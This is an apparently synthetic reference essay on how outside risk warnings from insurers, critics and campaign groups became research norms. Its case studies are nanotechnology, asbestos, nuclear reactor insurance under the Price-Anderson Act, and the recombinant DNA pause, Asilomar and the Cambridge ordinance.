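# How outside risk warnings about new technologies become research norms

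## What an outside warning is, and how to tell whether it was taken up

In January 2002 the German reinsurer Munich Re, which insures insurance companies, published a report on the risks of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at sizes below about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. The report drew very little response. Munich Re's competitor Swiss Re published a similar report in May 2004, which drew a worldwide response. After that, researchers could openly discuss and study the risks of nanoparticles. Arie Rip and Marloes van Amerom recount this history in a chapter of *Governing Future Technologies* (2010).

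An outside warning is a public claim that a technology may cause harm, made by people who neither develop the technology nor fund its development. Insurers, campaign groups and independent critics have issued such warnings about asbestos, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and artificial intelligence, sometimes years before the people working on the technology raised the matter. Some of these warnings ended up in research budgets, codes of conduct and laws, but others were not taken up. *Reflexive co-evolution and governance patterns* (2017) traces the idea of an "early warning" to the early 1960s and the debate over *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides.

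Whether someone is an outsider depends on their position, not their expertise. A toxicologist who tests nanoparticles that other people make is an outsider to nanotechnology, even if she understands the particles better than their makers do. The molecular biologists who called for a pause in their own gene-splicing experiments in 1974 were insiders, so their case is useful mainly for comparison.

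A research norm is a shared expectation about how researchers should work, whether or not anyone has written it down or enforces it. Uptake is a research field's acceptance of a warning. A field can take up a mistaken warning or ignore a sound one, so uptake doesn't show whether the warning was correct.

### Five stages of uptake

A warning can be accepted to different degrees, so comparing the cases requires a common scale. The scale below was created for this reference and does not come from any author named here.

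| Stage | What shows it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate topic | Researchers discuss the harm in their own journals and meetings, and argue about its size more than about whether anyone should raise it | Press coverage, or a public denial |
| Funded research | A funder sets money aside to study the harm, and research groups publish results | A call for more research |
| Written rule | A code, guideline, grant condition or law names the harm and states a duty | A general promise to act responsibly |
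| Rule with a penalty | Someone who breaks the rule can lose a grant, a publication, a licence or money, ideally with a case where this happened | A threat that nobody has the power to carry out |
| Changed practice | Inspections, surveys, laboratory records or halted projects show people working differently | The rule itself, or a signatory's own word |

The stages are listed roughly from least to most demanding, but they need not occur in that order. Rip and van Amerom found that work on nanoparticle risks, and debate about regulating them, began before risk was on any official agenda, although this activity later looked like the carrying out of a decision. An insurer can also make a risky practice expensive when no research rule exists.

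Whether a norm exists and whether people follow it need separate evidence. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and looks for evidence of norms in the justifications people offer. Its example is the United States, which explained at length why it needed to keep land mines in Korea. The United States would have had nothing to explain if it had not recognised the emerging norm against mines. By the same test, a laboratory that skips a safety check and then publishes its reasons shows that a norm exists, even though it broke that norm.

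Changed practice is the hardest stage to confirm. As concern about nanoparticles grew, some companies stopped making products that contained them, while others only removed the word "nano" from their labels, and shoppers could not have told the difference.

### Who warns, and what they stand to gain

Insurers know what earlier technologies cost once they went wrong. They also insure many industries, so they may notice the same material in cosmetics, tyres and paint while each manufacturer sees only its own use of it. They rely on others for toxicology. They want to avoid ruinous claims, and a warning may also help them justify narrower cover or a higher price. But they also want to sell cover for new products, which gives them a reason not to exaggerate.

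Campaign groups tend to know how earlier controversies went and who is likely to bear the harm. They are practised at what Finnemore and Sikkink call framing, which means finding the words that turn a technical matter into a public one. Finnemore and Sikkink think it is very difficult to explain why such people campaign without referring to empathy, altruism and belief in the cause. The groups also depend on attention and donations, and alarming claims bring in both. Finnemore and Sikkink note that many emerging norms never win enough support to spread, so Swiss Re's *Nanotechnology* (2004) goes too far in saying that once a pressure group's concern has become a political issue, its passage into law is "only a question of time".

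Independent critics include writers, unaffiliated engineers and scientists from neighbouring fields. Some understand the mechanism of harm better than anyone else. They can gain a reputation and sometimes find work. Kaiser and colleagues, for example, observe that toxicologists welcomed nanotechnology as a chance to change their own discipline, while crystallographers mostly kept their distance from it.

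A critic without an organisation is also the easiest outsider to shut out. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) coined the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to draw a public line between science and everything else. The line brings them authority and careers, denies both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protects research from political interference. An outside warning affects all of these interests, so scientists in the field may accept that a harm deserves study while insisting that the person who pointed it out is not a scientist.

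### How insurers treat a risk they cannot price

Insurers use past losses to set premiums. Suppose 10,000 similar factories buy fire insurance, and in the past they have had about 50 fires a year at an average cost of $400,000. The expected loss is 50 × $400,000, or $20 million a year, which comes to $2,000 per factory. The insurer adds its expenses, a profit and a margin for bad years to get the premium. It can't calculate this premium without an estimate of how often losses will occur and how large they will be.

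A new kind of harm may have no record of losses. It may also be slow to appear, so that insurers collect premiums for years before the first claim while the product spreads. Asbestos is the standard example. Bassi (2010), in slides for a meeting of actuaries, dates Swiss Re's first asbestos payment to December 1966. By 2004 asbestos had cost US insurers $55 billion, and Bassi gives an estimate of $275 billion for total future losses.

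Harm that affects many customers causes a different problem, because an insurer can't average it out by selling more policies. If *n* policies each have a loss variance of σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average loss is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]. Factory fires are nearly independent, so ρ is close to zero and the variance shrinks as the insurer adds customers. If all the customers use the same harmful material, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many policies the insurer sells. Reinsurers are especially exposed because they carry losses from many insurers.

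Swiss Re worried about harm that builds up unnoticed and then produces many late claims at once. It did not treat novelty alone as a threat, because insurers had coped when welding replaced riveting and plastic replaced metal. The resulting claims had arrived one at a time, so insurers could adjust.

An insurer in this position can still limit what it might have to pay. The bluntest tool is an exclusion, a clause that removes a named kind of loss from the policy's cover. Without one, the insurer may be giving silent cover, where the policy covers a new risk only because its wording doesn't mention that risk. Swiss Re acknowledged that existing contracts generally already covered nanotechnology products.

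An insurer can cap a risk instead of excluding it. Swiss Re advised insurers to limit their commitment until they could at least work out their own worst case. One way is "claims-made" cover, which pays only for claims that arrive during the policy period, so an illness that surfaces thirty years later does not lead to claims on old policies. Another is a clause that assigns a series of related claims to a single year, usually that of the first known loss. This prevents "stacking", in which one cause of harm uses up the full limit of several years' policies.

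The insurer can also demand information, some of which requires research. It needs to know where customers use a material, how widely, and with what precautions. It also needs agreed definitions, because nobody can write an exclusion for a substance that has no settled name. Swiss Re therefore called for standard terminology and long-term toxicity tests, and suggested that companies might have to disclose their use of nanomaterials. CORDIS's *Insurance industry warned of nanotechnology risks*, a European Commission news item, presented the message more sharply, as advice that insurers might need to reconsider covering such products until more was known. A manufacturer that fears losing its liability cover has a reason to pay for toxicology. Even so, according to a 2014 article from the insurer Zurich, summarised by the Food Packaging Forum, insurers and regulators still could not produce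 reliable risk estimates for engineered nanomaterials, and companies often did not report using them.

### Why some warnings get further than others

Finnemore and Sikkink studied how norms spread among states. At first, "norm entrepreneurs" persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. Once roughly a third of states have adopted it, the norm may reach a tipping point, and others then follow quickly because they want to belong and to look legitimate. In the final stage, people obey the norm without thinking about it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, then spread to some forty-eight more in twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it.

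The one-third figure has no obvious counterpart in research, where one large funder may matter more than a hundred laboratories. Two of Finnemore and Sikkink's other ideas apply better: "critical states", those whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose, and the point that professional training turns norms into habits. Their stages are based on how many actors accept a norm, while the five stages of uptake are based on how much an actor gives up by accepting it.

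Timing matters too. The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that an issue reaches the government's agenda when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. These "policy windows" close, so those who succeed usually had a proposal ready. Rip and van Amerom draw on Kingdon to conclude that Swiss Re's report would have failed if it had appeared two years earlier. The contrast with Munich Re only partly supports this, because Munich Re had raised its concerns in general terms, whereas Swiss Re compared nanoparticles directly with asbestos. The content may therefore have mattered as well as the date.

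David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that while a technology is young, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He recommended that people favour technologies they can correct later, for example by building many small units instead of a few huge ones, and that they keep alternatives available.

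The dilemma is real, but forty years of experience suggest that it is not crippling. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still emits known pollutants that regulators know how to limit. The article also ranks risks from scientific research itself among the better managed, and those from diffuse, loosely defined capabilities among the worst managed. If that pattern holds, a warning about a dangerous experiment should be more likely to be taken up than a warning about a technology with many uses.

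All these accounts allow for a person or group that brings about the change. Rip (2010), in *De facto Governance of Nanotechnologies*, doubts that there always is one. He uses "de facto governance" for rules that emerge without anyone being in charge. A regulator reviews its existing law, a company drafts a code, a funder adds a line to a grant call, and each then has to take account of what the others have done. After a while, these arrangements are hard to reverse. This makes it hard to credit any single warning with the change. Rip and van Amerom add that participants later describe a neater sequence, in which each step led to the next, because it helps their current case for more risk research. Dates and budgets are therefore more reliable evidence than participants' recollections.

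### Uptake as a way to win acceptance

On a rival view, uptake mainly serves to make a technology acceptable. This view draws much of its material from Kaiser and colleagues, who describe an "assessment regime" in which ethicists, campaign groups, think tanks and reinsurers have different aims but all work on the terms on which society will accept a new technology. They treat assessment as part of how a technology gets made, and reject the charge that it is only talk.

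Kurath (2009) examined codes and public engagement projects in nanotechnology and concluded that they had not so far led to greater democracy or responsibility. Genus and Stirling complain that European policy on responsible innovation focuses more on how to carry out a chosen technology than on whether to choose a different one.

The order of events also gives the rival view some support. Nordmann (2010), in *Philosophy of Technoscience in the Regime of Vigilance*, remarks that the nanotechnology field set out from the beginning to evaluate its own promise and peril. The United States held a high-level workshop on nanotechnology's social implications soon after announcing its national research programme in 2000, before either reinsurer had published on the subject. An ethics programme is therefore weak evidence that anyone heeded a warning.

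If the only purpose of taking up a warning were to win public acceptance, uptake should be strongest where the public can see it, in consultations and codes, and should fade where it begins to cost researchers money or limit their freedom. The last two stages of the scale are therefore the most informative. Motives alone don't show whether a warning was taken up. Swiss Re itself urged industry to take public misgivings seriously partly because protest can slow a technology down, and a rule that a company adopts for that reason can still constrain it if someone else has the power to enforce it.

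## Asbestos and nuclear power: insurers act before researchers do, 1898 to 1975

Britain first regulated asbestos dust in 1931, thirty-three years after the first official warning, and inspectors hardly enforced the rules. Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos*, in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), counts two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The book reviews a series of hazards and concludes that authorities often ignored early warnings, and even "loud and late" ones. Most of its cases are harms that proved real, so it can't show how often such warnings are false.

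### Asbestos dust: warnings from 1898 to 1918

Mining of white asbestos began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to work as a British factory inspector, listed asbestos among four dusty trades that plainly harmed workers. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. Deane understood that the harm would be hard to prove, because every unhealthy trade has a few long-serving workers who seem to thrive in it. Only comparative death statistics, which the inspectors had no time to collect, could show how many of their workmates had died. Nobody acted on her report, although it circulated widely among politicians and nobody refuted it.

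In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now trying to keep the dust down. Nobody checked the man's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, again with little effect.

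The British inspector Edgar Collis reported in 1910 that five workers had died of phthisis, a wasting lung disease, within five years at a factory with fewer than 40 staff. Yet *A Study of Pulmonary Function in Asbestosis* (Regan, 1971) reports that a Home Office study of 40 asbestos workers in 1910 and 1911 found no evidence of a serious hazard. The sample was small, and asbestos weaving had been an important industry for only about 15 years, so not many of the workers can have breathed the dust for long.

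Life insurers acted before better evidence was available. Frederick Hoffman, who analysed deaths for the Prudential Insurance Company, wrote in a bulletin of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1918) that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to insure asbestos workers because they assumed the work was unhealthy. Hoffman had very little proof of disease, although Gee and Greenberg write that the insurers had seen enough. Prudential's records held 13 deaths of asbestos workers. Three of them, or 23 per cent, were from tuberculosis, compared with 27 per cent of deaths in all the mineral-dust trades in the same records. Hoffman called the asbestos figures insufficient for definite conclusions.

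Insurers could act first because they needed less evidence. An insurer that wrongly turns away a small group of workers loses a few premiums, whereas a government that restricts a trade has to justify the restriction to the owners of the affected businesses.

Refusing to insure these workers protected the insurers from losses but did not lead to any research. Each company decided privately whom to insure and had no duty to find out whether its suspicion was correct. Hoffman reported the practice in print and called for an urgent medical investigation, but no doctor or official had to respond. The refusal also put no pressure on the factories, because the policies were on workers' lives. Families went without insurance, and employers paid nothing extra.

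Refusing to insure asbestos workers may even have reduced what insurers could learn, since a company that did so would have no more asbestos deaths to count. Dublin (1917), in *Causes of Death, by Occupation*, explained that the big insurers were well placed to study occupational disease because they paid so many claims on workers' lives and recorded each person's job and cause of death. Four decades later, underwriters were still discussing asbestos among themselves. The Home Office Life Underwriters Association (1957), an American trade body for staff at insurers' head offices, included a presentation on asbestos workers' health in its April meeting proceedings. A surviving copy carries a plaintiff's exhibit stamp from a later lawsuit.

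### The study of 1930 and the rules of 1931

Doctors eventually prompted the research. In 1924 Nellie Kershaw, an asbestos worker, died in Rochdale, where the manufacturer Turner Brothers was based. Her doctor said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year, and a pathologist published her case in the *British Medical Journal*. In 1928 another doctor described an asbestos worker who had scarred lungs but not tuberculosis, the usual alternative explanation.

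The Factory Inspectorate then asked a doctor, Merewether, and an engineer, Price, to study the problem. Their *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (1930) covered 363 workers in asbestos textile mills. About a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by the dust. Nobody with less than four years in the trade had it. For those with 20 years or more, Gee and Greenberg give a rate of 66 per cent, while Ozonoff, writing on the public health blog The Pump Handle, gives 80 per cent. The true rate was probably higher than the study showed, because Merewether and Price examined only current workers and missed those who had left through illness. In his half of the report, Price explained how to suppress the dust.

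The 1931 rules required dust control and medical checks, and came with a compensation scheme. They applied only to parts of the manufacturing process, so they did not cover people who cut, sprayed or fitted asbestos elsewhere.

Bartrip's *Too Little Too Late* cites an official report of 1928 that credited inspectors' earlier pressure for ventilation and enclosed machinery with reducing the number of cases. But cleaner air also made the remaining danger harder to see. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so the illness doctors see today comes from dust inhaled decades ago, and a manufacturer can always reply that conditions have since improved. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". Murray gave an early version of the manufacturers' reply in 1906, and company doctors were still giving it in the 1960s.

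### Companies that held the evidence on cancer

In 1932 a freelance investigator named Tage told Britain's Trades Union Congress about three workers who had both asbestosis and cancer. The congress's medical adviser, a former chief medical inspector of factories, suggested paying Tage a small fee to be rid of him. Lynch and Smith (1935) described lung cancer in a 57-year-old man with asbestosis and found no earlier report of lung cancer in asbestos miners or mill workers. German authorities accepted that asbestos caused lung cancer and began compensating workers for it in 1943.

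Asbestos companies controlled much of the evidence. By the end of the 1940s the industry had two unpublished American reports of excess respiratory cancers in mice. Turner Brothers had its own staff look for lung cancer in Rochdale three times. They found none, but the company doctor admitted to knowing nothing about statistics. In 1953 the company asked an independent epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to study its workers' deaths. He found that those exposed for 20 years or more had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2013, included a chapter on why businesses had not reacted to early warnings with precaution.

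In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked 45 of 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, to asbestos. Some of the victims had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children.

After a manufacturer refused access to its records, Irving Selikoff, a New York chest physician, used the membership lists of a trade union, which covered 1,522 insulation workers in and around New York and Newark (Selikoff 1964). Of 392 workers with 20 years or more of exposure, 339, or 86 per cent, had asbestosis. Their lung cancer rate was seven times normal. These workers used asbestos products but did not make them, and the British rules did not cover that kind of work.

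On the five-stage scale, asbestosis was a legitimate topic by 1928 and had funded research by 1930. A written rule with a penalty followed in 1931, but the penalty was weak, with only two prosecutions in 37 years. Practice changed in some factories. The link between asbestos and cancer entered the medical literature in 1935, but Britain's revised rules of 1969 still set a dust limit without taking it into account. The rules covered only manufacturers until the 1980s, when they were extended to users under pressure from trade unions, victims' families and a television documentary. Britain and the European Union adopted full bans in 1998 and 1999. None of these steps can be traced to the insurers' refusal.

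### Why insurers would not cover a reactor accident

Insurers had much more influence over nuclear power, because the companies that wanted to build reactors needed insurance. The Atomic Energy Commission, the US agency that both promoted and regulated the industry, saw the danger before insurers did and set up a committee on reactor hazards in 1947. *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early US nuclear regulation (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), also describes deliberate safety tests on experimental reactors from 1953. The insurers contributed by making the size of a possible accident a problem for Congress.

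A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors. At hearings on the bill, Francis McCune of General Electric warned that a major accident could cost more than any contractor or insurance company was worth. The Atomic Energy Commission then gave ten insurance executives access to its records and sites. They reported in June 1955 that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything known in industry. Insurers had no history of reactor accidents on which to base their prices, and one accident could produce claims from a whole district at once.

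No single company could carry that risk, so insurers formed three pools. Each member of the two largest pools put up at least $25,000. By May 1956 the pools could offer between $60 million and $65 million in coverage per plant. The most that insurers had ever offered another American industry was $15 million.

Congress wanted to know how much damage a reactor accident could do, so the commission asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to estimate it and published the results in March 1957 as WASH-740. The report assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about 30 miles from a large city, with 180 days of radioactive waste built up in its core. For the worst case, in which half of that material escaped, it estimated up to 3,400 deaths, up to 43,000 injuries and between $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage, depending mostly on the weather.

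The researchers also asked experts how likely such a release was. Many refused to give a number. The others gave estimates from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, and the report warned that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". For a $7 billion accident, the expected loss would be $70,000 a year at the highest estimate and $7 a year at the lowest. No insurer could set a premium from a range that wide. The pools' provisional price for liability cover on the Dresden plant in Illinois was $250,000 a year, and they promised to return a large part of such premiums after ten years if losses stayed low.

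### What the Price-Anderson Act did

President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on 2 September 1957. The operator of a large reactor had to buy all the private liability insurance it could get, which was then $60 million. The government would pay the next $500 million of claims. The act capped liability at $560 million, and a court could divide the money among the victims if claims exceeded that. Congress could vote more money but did not have to.

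The commission had wanted no ceiling, because nobody could justify a particular figure. James Ramey, staff director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, picked the $500 million ceiling as the midpoint between zero and a billion. He had no hard evidence for a realistic figure, and all the damage estimates in the table below came later.

| Estimate of property damage | Amount | Share covered by $60 million of private insurance | Share covered by the full $560 million |
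|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, June 1956: complete release from a 200-megawatt (electrical) plant, low figure | $180 million | 33% | 100% |
| The same accident, high figure | $900 million | 7% | 62% |
| WASH-740, March 1957: worst case | $7 billion | 0.9% | 8% |

In the WASH-740 worst case, $6.44 billion of property damage would have had no guaranteed payer, even if deaths and injuries had received nothing.

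Chet Holifield, a California congressman who supported nuclear power, opposed the Act. He argued that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not fully cover a reactor, Congress should not help utilities build one near a city. He wanted the first plants on isolated government land. On this reading, the Act removed the pressure that insurers had created. A utility choosing between a remote site and a cheaper one near its customers no longer had to worry about claims above the cap. The insurers had no reason to worry about those claims either, since they would lose the same $60 million in a $1 billion accident as in a $7 billion one. Both still had reason to prevent accidents, because the insurers could lose that $60 million and the utility could lose its reactor. The insurance pools also planned their own inspections.

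The opposite reading is that the Act allowed the industry to exist under public safety rules. According to an EBSCO reference article, no plant could have operated without it. McCune told Congress that General Electric would stop work on Dresden if the bill failed, and Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, said it would not load fuel into its reactor. These threats may have been exaggerated, since industry representatives had privately assured the commission's chairman in 1956 that a delay would not hold up their programmes. The Act did add safety rules. It gave the expert committee on reactor safeguards a legal footing, made its reports public and required a hearing on each reactor. The insurance executives had called in 1955 for such a committee to continue, and leaders of two of the pools backed the change in 1957.

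The Act therefore replaced some of the insurers' financial pressure with public scrutiny, which was weaker. The House rejected Holifield's amendment, which would have forbidden a licence whenever the safeguards committee objected, so the final decision stayed with an agency that was also responsible for promoting the industry.

Nuclear safety was a legitimate topic by 1947 and had funded research by 1953. Practice had also begun to change before the insurers became involved, with designers enclosing reactors in steel or concrete containment buildings in the early 1950s. The insurers then helped bring about the written rule of 1957, which penalised operators without the required cover by denying them a licence.

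WASH-740 had a longer effect on research than the Act did. Time magazine judged that its figures had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. When Brookhaven updated the study in 1964 and 1965, the estimates rose because reactors had become larger. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new figures as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, refuting WASH-740 became a priority for the commission. The commission eventually replied with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which tried to calculate the probabilities that the 1957 report had left to guesswork. It estimated that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. Although the commission had a stake in that result,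 the earlier damage estimate had still led to years of funded research.

A White House memo on *Enrolled Bill H. R. 15323 Price-Anderson Act Amendments* (1974) describes a plan to gradually shift nuclear liability coverage from the government to private sources. Operators now buy $500 million of private insurance per site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports a total pool of more than $16 billion. The Price-Anderson Act now runs until the end of 2065, and people who want a government backstop for AI losses cite it as a model.

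### What asbestos later cost insurers

Liability insurers had no such ceiling on asbestos. They had covered the manufacturers while life insurers were turning away the workers. Gee and Greenberg think insurers forgot the precaution of 1918. The underwriters' meeting of 1957 suggests instead that what life insurers knew did not reach the people who wrote liability policies.

Mesothelioma appears about 40 years after first exposure on average, so a policy sold in 1950 could produce a claim in 1990. Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while still profitable, to handle the claims against it. Turner Brothers arranged in 1994 to pay up to £1 billion. In the early 1990s Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, nearly collapsed under American pollution claims, many of them for asbestos. Because of these losses, insurers watch for materials that might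 cause similar ones, and Swiss Re compared carbon nanotubes with asbestos in 2004.

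## Genetic engineering: a pause by scientists and a conflict over crops, 1973 to 2004

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They could put this recombinant DNA into a bacterium, which copied the foreign gene every time it divided. Unlike asbestos companies, which had withheld evidence of harm, these researchers warned about the risks of their own work before it had hurt anyone. When companies began selling genetically modified (GM) crops two decades later, much of the criticism came from outside the field, and officials handled that criticism badly.

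### From a private worry to a public pause

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was making hybrid DNA that included genes from SV40, a tumour virus. Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that such hybrids might get into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, which also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. Pollack objected before Berg's 1972 paper had appeared, when few people outside the field can have known about the work. This casts doubt on the claim in Toumey's *Narratives for Nanotech* (2005) that public fear ended the experiment.

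In June 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to alert the US National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the meeting, wrote that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem but did not ask anyone to stop work.

The committee, chaired by Berg, went further in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already carry. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged in the letter that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might mean losing some worthwhile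 research. Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had just carried out some of the leading experiments in the field.

Many scientists protested the pause, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed it. It lasted about seven months. Berg later objected to the word "moratorium" because the group never thought every experiment was dangerous, as he says in the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*.

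### How Asilomar matched precautions to risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. They mostly discussed how to restart recombinant DNA research safely. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles. Researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment, and they should match the strength of the containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

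| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Moving DNA between bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Moving DNA between bacteria that do not normally swap genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from monkeys or other warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inwards, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
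| High | Giving a very virulent human pathogen resistance to more antibiotics | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weak bacteria |
| Too dangerous for now | Cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or toxin genes | None judged adequate |

Monkey DNA ranked as riskier than frog DNA because the DNA of warm-blooded animals seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that infect people. Once a researcher had purified a piece of DNA, established what it did and judged it harmless, the work could move to a laboratory for low-risk experiments.

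The weakened bacteria were the main new idea. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, later defined three grades of them, EK1 to EK3, alongside four grades of laboratory, P1 to P4. For EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can hold around a trillion bacteria, so spilling a litre could still leave some 10,000 survivors. Researchers therefore also needed physical barriers, though using weaker bacteria could justify a laboratory with fewer barriers.

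Nobody at Asilomar knew how likely these accidents were. Berg and colleagues called the first estimates "difficult and intuitive". Reactor insurers had been unable to proceed without such probabilities, but choosing containment measures required only ranking experiments from less to more worrying, and the scientists were able to agree on a ranking in four days.

### Why researchers obeyed the 1976 guidelines

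The NIH advisory committee requested in the 1974 letter first met the day after Asilomar. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the next sixteen months of drafts and meetings, including a February 1976 hearing with public representatives. NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH (1976), and applied to the agency's own laboratories and to everyone it funded.

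The guidelines were not law, but other federal agencies adopted them and could enforce them on the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). A university biologist who ignored them risked losing that funding. According to training slides from the University of Oregon, the guidelines are a "term and condition" of NIH funding for recombinant DNA research, and at an institution that has such funding they cover even projects paid for by someone else.

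NIH also used this power. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had served on the committee that wrote the guidelines, but then tried to produce insulin using DNA carriers that the agency had not yet certified. Toumey reports that Thomas had to end the experiments, which publicly embarrassed his team. On the five-stage scale, this is a rule with a penalty, which NIH enforced within about two years after the rule appeared.

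The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH should not police research it also paid for. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest over reactors. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that Fredrickson still preferred guidelines to a statute, partly because NIH could revise them quickly. He published the committee's transcripts to avoid charges of secrecy.

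The approach did not bind private companies, because they did not need NIH money. Singer, who co-wrote the 1973 letter, wanted a federal law covering all such work, whoever paid for it. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by the end of 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. From 1980, companies could voluntarily register their experiments with NIH.

### What the citizens of Cambridge added

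On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard could build a P3 laboratory. Harvard had announced a public meeting about the building in a local newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory and invited a councillor to listen to the argument. The *Boston Phoenix* then ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", and one of the mayor's secretaries noticed it.

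The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been provoking Harvard for years. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, supplied him with arguments. Its members had written to the Asilomar participants demanding public participation, and they now warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci and his allies shifted the debate from the dangers scientists had discussed, to their staff or to the whole world, to residents' questions about Cambridge's own sewers and neighbourhoods. American cities have wide powers over public health.

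On 7 July the council voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and it later extended the halt by another three months. It also set up a citizens' review board. The City of Cambridge (1976) rejected filling the board with supporters, opponents and a few neutrals. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. Talbot says that none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand, though one, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, was close to Science for the People.

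The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra restrictions and health monitoring for laboratory staff. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the council turned nearly all of these recommendations into law in February, after voting down Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. The law banned P4 work in the city and created a local committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees.

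Scientists did change their behavior, but some of the risk only moved elsewhere. David Baltimore of MIT, who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that the city prohibited research that was "legal by NIH". Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT and Cold Spring Harbor, and the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert did some of his gene cloning at a British biological warfare laboratory.

The local law also applied to companies, which NIH could not regulate. Biogen, a biotechnology firm, chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980 although the rules were stricter there. The firm pointed out to the city that officials had repealed the rules by mistake in 1978. When the council rewrote them in 1981, Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, and opposed only a full permit review every year. It was about to spend millions of dollars on a building and wanted to be sure it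 could keep using it.

*Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) concludes that the strict ordinance helped anchor the industry in Cambridge. This probably overstates the ordinance's effect, since Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being near Harvard and MIT, and some Californian firms moved to avoid regulation. But the rules did not drive the industry away, and by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had similar ones.

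### How the rules became looser, and what they left out

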